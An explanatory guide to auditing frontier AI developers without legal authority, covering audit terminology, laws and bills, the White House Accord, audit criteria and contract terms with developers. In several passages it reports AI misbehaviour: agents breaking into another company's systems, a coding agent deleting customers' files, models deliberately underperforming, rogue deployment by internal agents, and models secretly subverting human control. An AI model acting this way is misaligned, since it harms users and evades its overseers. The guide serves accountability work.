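# Auditing AI developers without legal authority

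## What an audit without a regulator is

In an audit of an AI developer, an outside party systematically checks the developer's claims and practices against written criteria, using evidence that the public cannot see. The developer is the organisation that trains the AI system, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Many of the criteria come from the developer's own safety framework, a published policy on when a model is too dangerous and what the company will do in that case.

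Public authorities can order inspections of banks, airlines and drug makers, and punish companies that obstruct an inspection. Developers of the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, mostly admit outside auditors voluntarily. They test their own models and publish the results at release in a report called a system card, though it can give little detail about how they reached those results, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). An outside auditor can investigate those details, on terms the developer has accepted.

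### Audit, evaluation, verification and review

People in the field use several words for outside scrutiny, often interchangeably. Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test every new model for how much it could help someone build a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that scores above a set line.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for the field, defines both evaluation and verification. Several of its authors work for organisations that examine AI developers. An evaluation measures or describes some property of a model or of the organisation behind it, as when an outside laboratory puts biology questions to the model and reports the score. A verification settles whether a specific claim is true, as when someone inspects the test records to confirm that the developer tested the version it released and not an earlier one.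 "Review" is a looser word. It usually means that an expert reads what the developer has written, such as a draft risk report, and comments on the reasoning without gathering new evidence.

An auditor checking the same promise would read the unpublished test logs, interview the staff who approved the release, perhaps commission an evaluation, and then report whether the developer did what its framework requires. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to examine the whole organisation, including its information security and how it makes safety decisions, because a model can do harm even if it never goes on sale.

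Official documents do not keep to these meanings. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) groups evaluating, auditing and verifying under "third-party assessment". The main federal bill on the subject, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), reserves "audit" for checking whether a developer has followed its own framework and "assessment" for judging whether the framework is good enough. A developer that followed a weak framework could therefore pass the audit and fail the assessment. Anyone who reads that a company "has been audited" still needs to know what the outside party examined and against which criteria.

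### Where legal authority runs out

A regulator can lack authority over an AI developer because no statute exists, or because the statute does not cover the developer or the activity. An auditor should know which reason applies, because each lets the developer refuse an audit of different parts of its work.

No US federal statute requires outside audits of frontier models. Even the federal government's own testing before release is voluntary, under an executive order of 2 June 2026 reported in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI before he founded an institute to promote audits, said in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* that nobody forces the companies to work with outside experts and that they "kind of write their own rules".

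Even where a statute exists, a developer may fall outside it because of its location or size. A laboratory that trains its model abroad and does no business in a state may be beyond the reach of that state's courts, even if people there download and use the model. The FRONTIER Act would require yearly audits only of developers that, over the previous 36 months, took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A smaller company could train a frontier model, which the bill defines as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, without having to be audited.

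A statute that covers a developer may also fail to cover its internal use of models. Many duties begin when a company releases a model, but its staff may have used that model for months beforehand to write code or run research. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require a developer to publish a report on each model when it "deploys" the model, which the bill defines as making the model available to a third party, so internal use triggers no report. To close this gap, the bill would separately require large developers to send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. Without such a clause, an auditor who asks about unreleased models can rely only on the developer's goodwill.

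Other laws still apply where regulators have no power. If a developer contracts to give an auditor four weeks of access but cuts it off after one, the auditor can sue for breach, and the developer can sue an auditor who leaks its secrets. Someone harmed by an AI system may sue, and an audit report could be evidence of what the developer knew. The report might also help the defence. Brundage and colleagues expect companies that build on audited models to cite the audits as proof that they took reasonable care.

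Laws against false statements, in consumer protection and in the sale of securities, may also apply. A developer that announces a clean audit it never received risks legal action by a public authority or by investors who relied on the claim. These laws are of limited use to a developer's critics, because they generally take effect only after a false claim has been made and someone has discovered it. They also do not usually apply to a company that refuses an audit and stays quiet about it, since it has made no false claim.

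### The White House Accord

The most prominent American commitment to outside audits is a voluntary one. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that uses the administration's new term for AI. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which later White House statements list under SpaceX. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quoted the text at length. Each company undertook to put four layers of control in place:

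1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems;
3. an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

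The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. But the signatories accepted that over time it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

The accord originally had no dates. The administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on some when they met on 3 December 2026, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The target for the board committee is softer, since the companies "will aim" to have it meet by the same day, as quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with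 signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring one by signing an engagement letter.

The accord also does not say who may do the work, and Business Standard observed that it names no common auditor or testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that it does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with very different degrees of rigour. Avani Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but the complaint is sound. The clause on outside scrutiny asks only for independence, and the words "auditor or evaluator" would let a company hire someone to run a few tests on a model without giving them access to its internal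 records.

### What the laws require

NPR reported around the time of the signing that no law required outside evaluation of AI models. Legislators in several places have come close to requiring it, and the main legislative texts differ in how they treat outside auditors.

| Law or bill | What it provides | What it does not require |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and describe in it how they use third parties to assess risk | Hiring an outside auditor |
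| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents | Hiring an outside auditor |
| European Union, AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must evaluate them; developers that sign the code also agree to use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions | Signing the code; for those that do not sign, the Act only recommends outside evaluators |
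| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 | The state will run a pilot scheme with up to five approved verification organisations | Using one of those organisations |
| United States, FRONTIER Act | Would require a yearly outside audit of large developers and continuing outside assessment of the very largest | Anything yet: it is a bill, not a law |

Unlike in the American examples, developers that sell in the European Union face a regulator. The AI Act gives the European Commission powers to demand information and evaluate models, but developers have no general duty to commission an audit.

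Connecticut's scheme gives private verifiers a formal role for the first time. The state's consumer protection department will test whether approved organisations can check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, according to a bill analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Governor Ned Lamont signed the act in May 2026 and the pilot begins on 1 July 2027, according to the consultancy BABL AI. The scheme appeals to developers because a certificate would help them in court, though it would not shield them entirely from liability (AI Frontiers, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*). A Californian bill, SB 813, would have given developers full protection from liability, but it failed in 2026.

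The FRONTIER Act would change an auditor's position most. A large developer would have to hire a third party every year to check whether it follows its own framework. The third party would have a right to all the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, although the developer could require it to review them on the developer's premises and forbid copying. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. For the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months, an organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce would also judge whether the safeguards are adequate. It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. A developer that broke the rules on publication or the yearly audit could face a penalty of up to $1 million per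 violation, with each day counting as a separate violation.

None of this is in force. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, lead the bill's bipartisan sponsors. The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further step as of September. OpenAI supports the independent audits in the bill but has not endorsed the rest, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Even if Congress passed the bill at once, developers would have a year before they had to retain their first auditor.

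### The auditors and their position

A small group of organisations does most of this work, and not all of them call themselves auditors.

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit known for testing how much AI systems can do on their own.
- Apollo Research tests whether models deceive the people who train and use them.
- Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory that studies how AI systems behave; its head of governance chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group.
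- AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute) is Miles Brundage's non-profit, which argues for audits and works on standards for them.
- Commercial firms include Schellman, which came from cybersecurity assessment, and the consultancy Accenture, whose staff are to work inside Anthropic with access like that of employees.

Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test models before release, with the developers' agreement. Brundage and colleagues credit that institute and its American counterpart with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. This is good evidence that voluntary scrutiny can change what a company does.

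Because auditors need a developer's consent, the developer can also influence an audit's timing, scope and publication. Developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 are a recent example of access by contract. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to five business days of testing OpenAI's Astra model before its release. NPR found that SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and received four days. Under a voluntary standard among evaluators, such work often needs 20 business days or more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the law to require such evaluations, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

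An auditor without legal authority needs the developer's agreement to get in, to see the evidence, and to have anything done about the findings. A developer that refuses breaks no audit law, but refusing may still hurt it if someone else is watching. Anything other than legal authority that makes refusal harmful to the developer in this way is a lever. Brundage expects two levers to come from the market, with large customers asking for an audit before they buy and insurers asking for one before they write a policy.

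## Deciding what to audit against

An auditor of an AI developer usually has to choose the rules to audit against, whereas an auditor of a bank's accounts uses rules already fixed by law or the accounting profession. The developer also has to accept the rules before it gives the auditor access to its files. The same conduct can meet one set of rules and break another, so the auditor should settle the rules in writing before asking for any evidence.

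### Three meanings of due diligence

People who commission an audit often want to know whether a developer has done its "due diligence". The phrase has three meanings, and each leads to different criteria. Suppose a developer's own tests show that its coding agent sometimes deletes customers' files.

In responsible business, due diligence is a continuing process by which a company finds, prevents and accounts for the harm it may do to other people. The United Nations set out this process for human rights in its Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, applies a similar process to a wider range of harms, and OECD (2026) adapts it to AI. The OECD's process has six steps: build responsible conduct into policies and management, identify harms, stop or reduce them, track the results, tell people what the company has done, and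 help repair any damage. The coding agent's developer would look for the fault, fix it or delay the release, check that the fix worked, warn customers and help those who had lost work.

The OECD considers other AI frameworks weaker than its own guidance on consulting the people affected and repairing harm. An auditor who relied on those frameworks alone could easily overlook both. But the guidance is voluntary, and the OECD warns companies not to treat it as instructions for complying with the law. OECD Watch, which campaigned for a stronger text, complains that it fails to identify many of the risks AI poses to people and the environment. An auditor can take the sequence of steps from the guidance but will need to find a list of risks elsewhere.

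Negligence law addresses a narrower question at a later stage. If someone who has lost files sues, a court decides whether the developer took the care that a reasonable company would have taken. Brundage and colleagues describe the standard of care for deploying frontier AI as unsettled, so an auditor cannot promise that a developer with a good process would win in court. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that the auditor's findings may even help to prove negligence, which gives a developer's lawyers a reason to prefer narrow criteria.

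Investors use "due diligence" to mean the checks they make before they buy or fund a company. They may see very sensitive material, sometimes in an isolated digital workspace called a clean room, but they are protecting their own money. The deleted files matter to them if customers might leave or sue. Harm to people who can't leave or sue may not affect the price, so satisfying investors shows little about a developer's effect on the public. An auditor acting for the public needs due diligence in the first sense, a process for dealing with harm to others.

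### What makes criteria suitable

Accountants face a similar problem when they check claims that no accounting rule covers, such as a company's report on its environmental record. The international standard for this work, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), lists five characteristics of suitable criteria.

- Relevance: the results help the report's intended readers to make decisions. Checking that a safety framework is on the company's website is easy, but it tells a customer almost nothing about safety.
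- Completeness: the criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to change those decisions. Criteria that cover only released models fail readers who worry about what the company does with its models internally.
- Reliability: different auditors would reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. "Strong safeguards" fails, because two auditors would draw the line in different places.
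- Neutrality: the results are free from bias. A developer that lets the auditor test only the promises it knows it has kept will get a biased result, however careful the testing.
- Understandability: readers can follow the results. A score on a virology test means little unless the report explains what a model with that score could help someone do.

Two assessors could reach different verdicts on the same company if they choose different criteria. In the IAASB's example, one assessor might measure customer satisfaction by counting the complaints that the company resolved, and another by counting the customers who came back within three months.

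The standard does not allow vague descriptions of expectations to serve as criteria. The same tests apply however much confidence the work is meant to give, so even a short or cheap engagement needs suitable criteria. If the criteria are unsuitable and the client will not change them, the accountant must normally refuse to take the work on as an assurance engagement. An accountant who discovers the problem later must consider withdrawing, and one who stays must qualify the conclusion, make it adverse or decline to give one. Alternatively, the accountant can examine only the part of the subject for which suitable criteria exist and say in the report that the rest was left out. Readers must also be able to see the criteria, so that they know what a pass means.

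AI auditors who are not accountants can use the five tests without claiming to follow the whole standard. Most of the criteria available to them fail at least one of the tests.

### Four sources of criteria

The natural place to start is the developer's own safety framework. Homewood and colleagues counted 12 companies that had published one by May 2025. A developer can hardly call standards it wrote itself unfair. This matters a lot when the auditor has no legal power, because a finding that a company broke its public promise is hard to dismiss as the auditor's opinion.

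The main weakness of auditing a company against its own promises is that they aren't neutral. The company chose them and can rewrite them when they become inconvenient. Many are also too loose to test. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. Anthropic would comply with that statement whether or not it asked for input. Some companies define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released. If the whole industry became less careful, such a company could too and still comply.

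Frameworks are also incomplete. Brundage and colleagues checked whether the policies of developers including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic covered four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, poor information security, and harm from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. The policies fully covered only information security. A developer may also have more than one framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, overlaps with its older Preparedness Framework, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently. The auditor's contract should name the document and version that the audit will use.

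General standards are the second source. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and companies can be certified against it. The AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide from NIST, the US government's standards institute. The IAASB presumes that criteria are suitable if a recognised expert body issued them through an open process and they meet the readers' needs. Such standards also let readers compare developers.

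But both documents are meant for organisations of every kind, including a hospital that buys scheduling software. Under them, an organisation assesses its risks and decides for itself how much risk to accept. A frontier developer could satisfy either by documenting its process well, even if it used that process to approve dangerous models. The standards are more useful for testing whether the company keeps records, assigns responsibility and corrects its mistakes. The auditor should also read a developer's references to them closely. OpenAI, for example, describes its approach as "informed by" both, which is not a claim to comply with either.

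An auditor can also borrow a legal code from another jurisdiction, and the European Union's code of practice is a strong candidate. In the comparison by Brundage and colleagues, it fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and partly covers emotional dependence and similar harms. The Californian and New York laws fully cover only information security and do not cover emotional dependence and similar harms at all. OpenAI already presents its governance framework as the public summary of the one it keeps under the European code, so an American auditor who applied the code to OpenAI would ask for little that the company has not already accepted in Europe.

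A code, however, normally comes with an authority that interprets it. Outside that authority's jurisdiction, the auditor has to interpret the code, and the developer can dispute every reading. The IAASB also cautions that criteria for reports to regulators may not suit a wider readership. Members of the public could take "did not meet the European code" to mean that the company had broken the law. The report should explain that the auditor used the code only as a standard for comparison.

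Finally, auditors can write their own criteria. Brundage and colleagues want them to have this freedom, because an auditor confined to the developer's measures can check only what the developer chose to measure. But the developer never agreed to meet the auditor's criteria, and may reject the findings or refuse the audit. Auditors also have biases. For example, a laboratory that specialises in biology tests may come to think that every audit needs them.

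Two precautions help when criteria are written specially for an audit. The IAASB considers it desirable for the intended readers, or whoever commissions the work, to accept that the criteria suit their purposes. An auditor working for the public could show a draft of the criteria to large customers and independent researchers. Brundage and colleagues recommend recording the questions, measures and pass marks before the results are known, which stops the auditor from changing the standard afterwards.

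Most audits will need criteria from several sources. Most of the criteria should come from the developer's framework, since the developer will find those hardest to dispute. The auditor can then use the European code to identify risks the framework leaves out, and the general standards to test record-keeping and management. The auditor should add only a few criteria of its own, to fill the remaining gaps. Each finding should name the source of its criterion, so readers can tell a broken promise from a failure to meet a standard the developer never accepted.

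Another way to check whether a list of risks is complete is to compare it with records of past incidents. Brundage and colleagues compared their four kinds of risk with the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI. The four kinds covered every entry except those that did not involve frontier AI or did not cause very significant harm. This is useful evidence about ordinary failures, but past incidents cannot show whether the list leaves out disasters that have not happened yet, and safety frameworks are mostly about those.

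### Matching the engagement to the question

The auditor also has to choose a type of engagement (a single piece of work for a client). Four types are common in discussions of AI.

| Engagement | What the auditor examines | When it fits | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | A model, using tests the auditor chose | Readers want to know what the model can do, and the auditor has the skill and computing power to find out | Whether the developer acts on the results |
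| Methodology review | The design of the developer's tests and the conclusions it drew | Repeating the tests is impractical, or the developer can still change them | Mistakes in running the tests |
| Compliance review | The developer's conduct, compared with its own framework | The framework contains promises clear enough to test | Whether the framework is good enough |
| Whole-organisation audit | Models, computing hardware and management together | Readers want a conclusion about the company | Detail in any one area, unless the auditor has ample time and access |

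Independent evaluators need a form of access to the model that suits the question they are asking. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company gave outside teams early versions of GPT-5. Teams testing for biological and cyber risks received versions with and without safeguards. Several other teams could read the model's written reasoning, which can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming.

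An auditor who doubts a developer's results can rerun its tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers, suggests concentrating on results that are surprising or close to a danger threshold. Reruns can expose scoring errors, but a small difference between runs proves little because a model may answer the same question differently each time.

A methodology review can expose a test that measures the wrong thing. In a Frontier Model Forum example, a test of knowledge about pathogens might measure a general grasp of microbiology and reveal little about the ability to make a weapon. OpenAI chose a methodology review for its gpt-oss models because few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat its experiments. That reason is plausible, but an auditor should question it whenever a developer gives it, because the developer still runs the experiments in a review.

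Compliance reviews come closest to what most people expect of an audit. In a compliance review, as Homewood and colleagues define it, an independent outside party assesses whether a company follows its safety framework. Anthropic and the technology company G42 have committed to commissioning such reviews, they report. Homewood and colleagues prefer "review" because "audit" usually suggests a legal duty and a more formal process, but for the reader's purposes, a compliance review that draws on non-public evidence is still an audit.

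Such a review may also change behaviour. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees tended to perform better when they expected an audit, and note that staff may tell an outsider about problems they have kept from senior managers. The research comes from other fields, so the effect on AI developers is still a guess.

A developer could truthfully advertise either a limited or a thorough assessment as a third-party compliance review. In the "minimalist" version that Homewood and colleagues outline, the reviewer relies on high-level sources such as organisation charts and board minutes and grades the framework as written, and the company announces only that a review took place. In the "comprehensive" version, the reviewer also studies daily practice and technical systems and tests detailed controls every year. The company then publishes a summary and delays some of its plans until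 it complies in key areas.

Neither version settles whether the framework would keep people safe, which the FRONTIER Act would leave to a separate assessment.

### When a sound finding misleads

A correct finding about one model can give a false picture of the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when someone judges the whole company by one part of it or by a simplified version of it. They describe four ways this happens.

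The first is that the auditor may examine the wrong model. Developers keep many versions at once, including research models, previews for business partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An audit could correctly find that the main chatbot is well controlled but never examine a riskier internal tool. Accountants face this problem in other subjects too. The IAASB suggests that an auditor asked to report on a few successful environmental programmes should consider whether the company is leaving out more significant programmes with worse results.

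A finding can also go out of date within a month, even if the underlying model stays the same. The developer may give the model a new tool, relax a filter or change its standing instructions, and any of these can alter what the product does.

A system can also be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request in a single conversation but contribute to the same harm when other software links many small tasks. Conversely, a model with worrying tendencies may pose little risk if strong controls are in place.

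The last form concerns security. A company may protect its public service well but leave its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, poorly guarded. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

Their remedy is to audit the whole organisation, including who uses the company's computing hardware and for what. A developer's staff might reasonably object that a broad audit with little access would teach readers less than a thorough study of one model. Brundage and colleagues do allow a single audit to stay narrow if the auditor relates its conclusions to the wider company. Auditors without legal power will often have to work that way, and careful wording can keep them from claiming more than they found. A narrow audit can support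 the claim that "the safeguards on the version released on 1 March blocked the attacks we tried", but not the claim that "the company's safeguards are effective".

### Turning a vague promise into criteria

Before an auditor can apply a safety framework, someone has to make its promises testable. Homewood and colleagues compare three methods.

The auditor can grade each promise as written, which is cheap and easy to follow but leaves a lot to opinion. The company or a contractor can instead break each promise into controls, which are specific measures that are either in place or not. For example, if the company aims to keep its safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after release, the controls might include having two named staff members monitor it and reviewing possible threats every quarter. The third method is to rate how well developed each process is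 on a five-level scale, often with level three as the target.

Controls suit a first audit best, because a developer will find it harder to argue with a yes or no than with a grade. But a developer's safety case can still be wrong even if every control is in place. The developer may also pick controls it already meets, so the auditor should be free to reject some and add others.

A promise in OpenAI's governance framework shows what the work involves. OpenAI promises to document why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, after allowing for "appropriate safety margins". The document will cover foreseeable conditions in which the reasoning might no longer hold, and will draw on advice from an internal safety group and from external experts "as available and appropriate". The clause does not define an appropriate margin, set a deadline for the document or specify when outside advice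 is unnecessary. An auditor could turn the promise into three criteria.

1. **Safety margin.** Before the final tests, OpenAI recorded how close a result could come to the next risk tier before it would treat the model as having reached that tier, and it then followed its own rule. The evidence would be the dated rule with its editing history, the raw test results and the record of the release decision. The framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation, so there the auditor would look for a written reason for accepting the risk.
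2. **Conditions for thinking again.** The document existed before release, listed observable events that would undermine its reasoning, and named someone to watch for each. If one occurred, OpenAI reassessed the risk within 14 days. The evidence would be the document, monitoring and incident records, any reassessments, and interviews with the people named. If none of the events occurred, the auditor should report that OpenAI's response remains untested.
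3. **Outside advice.** The file for each model contains either an external expert's written recommendation and OpenAI's reply, or a reason for consulting nobody, dated before release. The evidence would be those papers and, where OpenAI did consult an expert, direct confirmation from that person.

All three criteria apply to every model covered by the framework that OpenAI released during the audit period. The auditor should compile the list from release records, because a sample chosen by the company could leave out the worst case. To test reliability, two members of the audit team can apply the criteria separately to the same file and compare their answers.

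The criteria are stricter than OpenAI's promise. This clause doesn't commit OpenAI to a 14-day limit or to setting its margins before the final tests, so it could keep the promise and still fail the audit. The auditor should show the company the criteria before work begins and correct any misunderstanding of how the company operates, but should not let it lower the pass mark. The report should print OpenAI's original wording beside each criterion and state which of the two the company failed to meet. Passing all three criteria would show only that OpenAI had followed a disciplined process. To learn whether the risks were acceptable, the auditor would have to examine the tests themselves, through a methodology review or an independent evaluation.

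## Agreeing access, publication and exit with the developer

Once the auditor and the developer have settled the criteria, they need a contract. The auditor's rights to see evidence and publish findings come from this contract, so the auditor should negotiate them before the work begins, while it can still turn the job down.

An auditor without agreed publication rights may be unable to report what it finds. In its early work, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under non-disclosure agreements that covered everything it did, and it had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked readers not to think of either model as "audited".

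### Three arrangements

Terms have improved since then, though unevenly. In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers may publish non-commercial research under these contracts, but only after OpenAI reviews it and approves it in writing.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI accepted less control in a pilot that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR assessed whether AI agents inside the four companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report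 that no company could veto.

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements for embedded assessments, in which outside staff work inside the company. It presents them as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the announcements at length. The four organisations have different jobs:

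- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its responses.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the tests with which OpenAI checks whether its trained models behave as intended.
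- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is to monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to an audit.

| Term | OpenAI's contract excerpts, November 2025 | METR's pilot, February to March 2026 | OpenAI's embedded assessments, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
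| Evidence | Models and information that OpenAI chooses to provide | Best internal models, their raw reasoning, and information about internal use | Differs by organisation; Apollo gets code, data, training results and approved staff |
| Public report | Needs OpenAI's written approval | Needs no approval; companies see a draft a week ahead | Apollo publishes its own conclusions; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
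| Redaction | OpenAI can refuse to release any confidential information | Companies can remove any non-public information about themselves | OpenAI can remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Telling readers about redactions | No promise | Only where METR considers them highly relevant | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
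| Statements by staff | Confidential | Company must approve disclosure | Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof |
| Leaving early | Not in the excerpts | Silent exit, until the company approves the release of its information | OpenAI named the participants in advance |

### Scope

A scope clause is weak if it names only a topic and lets the developer decide which models and records the topic covers. Apollo Research may have had this problem with OpenAI. It agreed to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that tough tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), by 4 December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had complained on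 social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole scope as one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access the company first planned to give. Chen said that the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitoring tools and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. The dispute matters because training records cannot show whether models misbehaved later, when OpenAI's staff used them. If Apollo gets only these records, it cannot properly judge at least one of its four claims. Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, expects Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

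A strong scope clause lists the models, training runs, types of record and dates that the audit covers, and requires both sides to agree to any change in writing. It also lets the auditor follow leads beyond that list, or report that the developer refused to allow it. One strength of OpenAI's agreement with METR is that METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments within the chosen training run. However, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. An auditor in METR's position should publish both the proposed and agreed scopes in its report, so that readers can see what the developer declined to have audited.

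### Access to systems and staff

A clause that ties the auditor's access to that of an internal team is better than a promise of "reasonable" access, because the developer will usually decide what is reasonable. Anthropic took this approach in October 2026, when it gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Under such a clause, the two sides can settle many disputes over a file by checking whether the internal team can open it.

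The auditor also needs to talk to the developer's employees. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on AI alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI, by contrast, selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. But an auditor rarely knows in advance which junior engineer has noticed a problem, and the engineer may keep quiet if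 managers will learn of the conversation.

A strong clause would allow private interviews with anyone willing to talk and forbid the developer from punishing them for it. OpenAI employees have a recent reason to want this in writing, because the company fired three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said that OpenAI cited contact with a third party through "unsanctioned channels", according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns.

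The contract should also start counting the auditor's days only when access works. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the two non-profits received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits.

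### Confidentiality

The confidentiality clause in OpenAI's excerpts covers any information about the company that a tester receives, everything the tester produces, and the terms of the contract itself. Results from unreleased models stay confidential, including results from early versions of a model that has since gone on sale, which are often the versions testers see. One excerpt ends the duty after two years, except for trade secrets. An auditor who learned of a fault in March 2027 might have to wait until March 2029 to speak about it, long after the company had replaced the model. The excerpts allow disclosures that a law or court order requires, but they make no exception for an auditor who wants to warn the authorities of an urgent danger.

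A strong confidentiality clause lists the few kinds of information that must stay secret and sets an end date for each. It allows the auditor to disclose that the audit took place and on what terms, and to warn a public authority of serious danger.

Developers have good reason to fear leaks, so an auditor that wants narrower confidentiality terms has to show that it can keep secrets. METR sorts information into six levels of sensitivity, refers to each unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers evaluating a model see its output. It warns staff that even confirming they lack access can reveal information. It also tells them not to comment on developers based on non-public information, which keeps some of the best-informed outsiders out of public debate.

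A developer that sees an auditor's test questions could train a model to pass them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts, so an auditor can reasonably ask for a clause that keeps its tests from the developer.

### Drafts and redactions

An auditor benefits from showing the developer a draft, because the developer can catch mistakes and accidental leaks. A weak review clause requires the developer to approve the text, with no deadline and no limit on its reasons for refusing. METR worked under an approval clause when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, although its earlier pilot had none. They informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion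 about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An auditor should put such an understanding into the contract, because a company under pressure might abandon an informal one.

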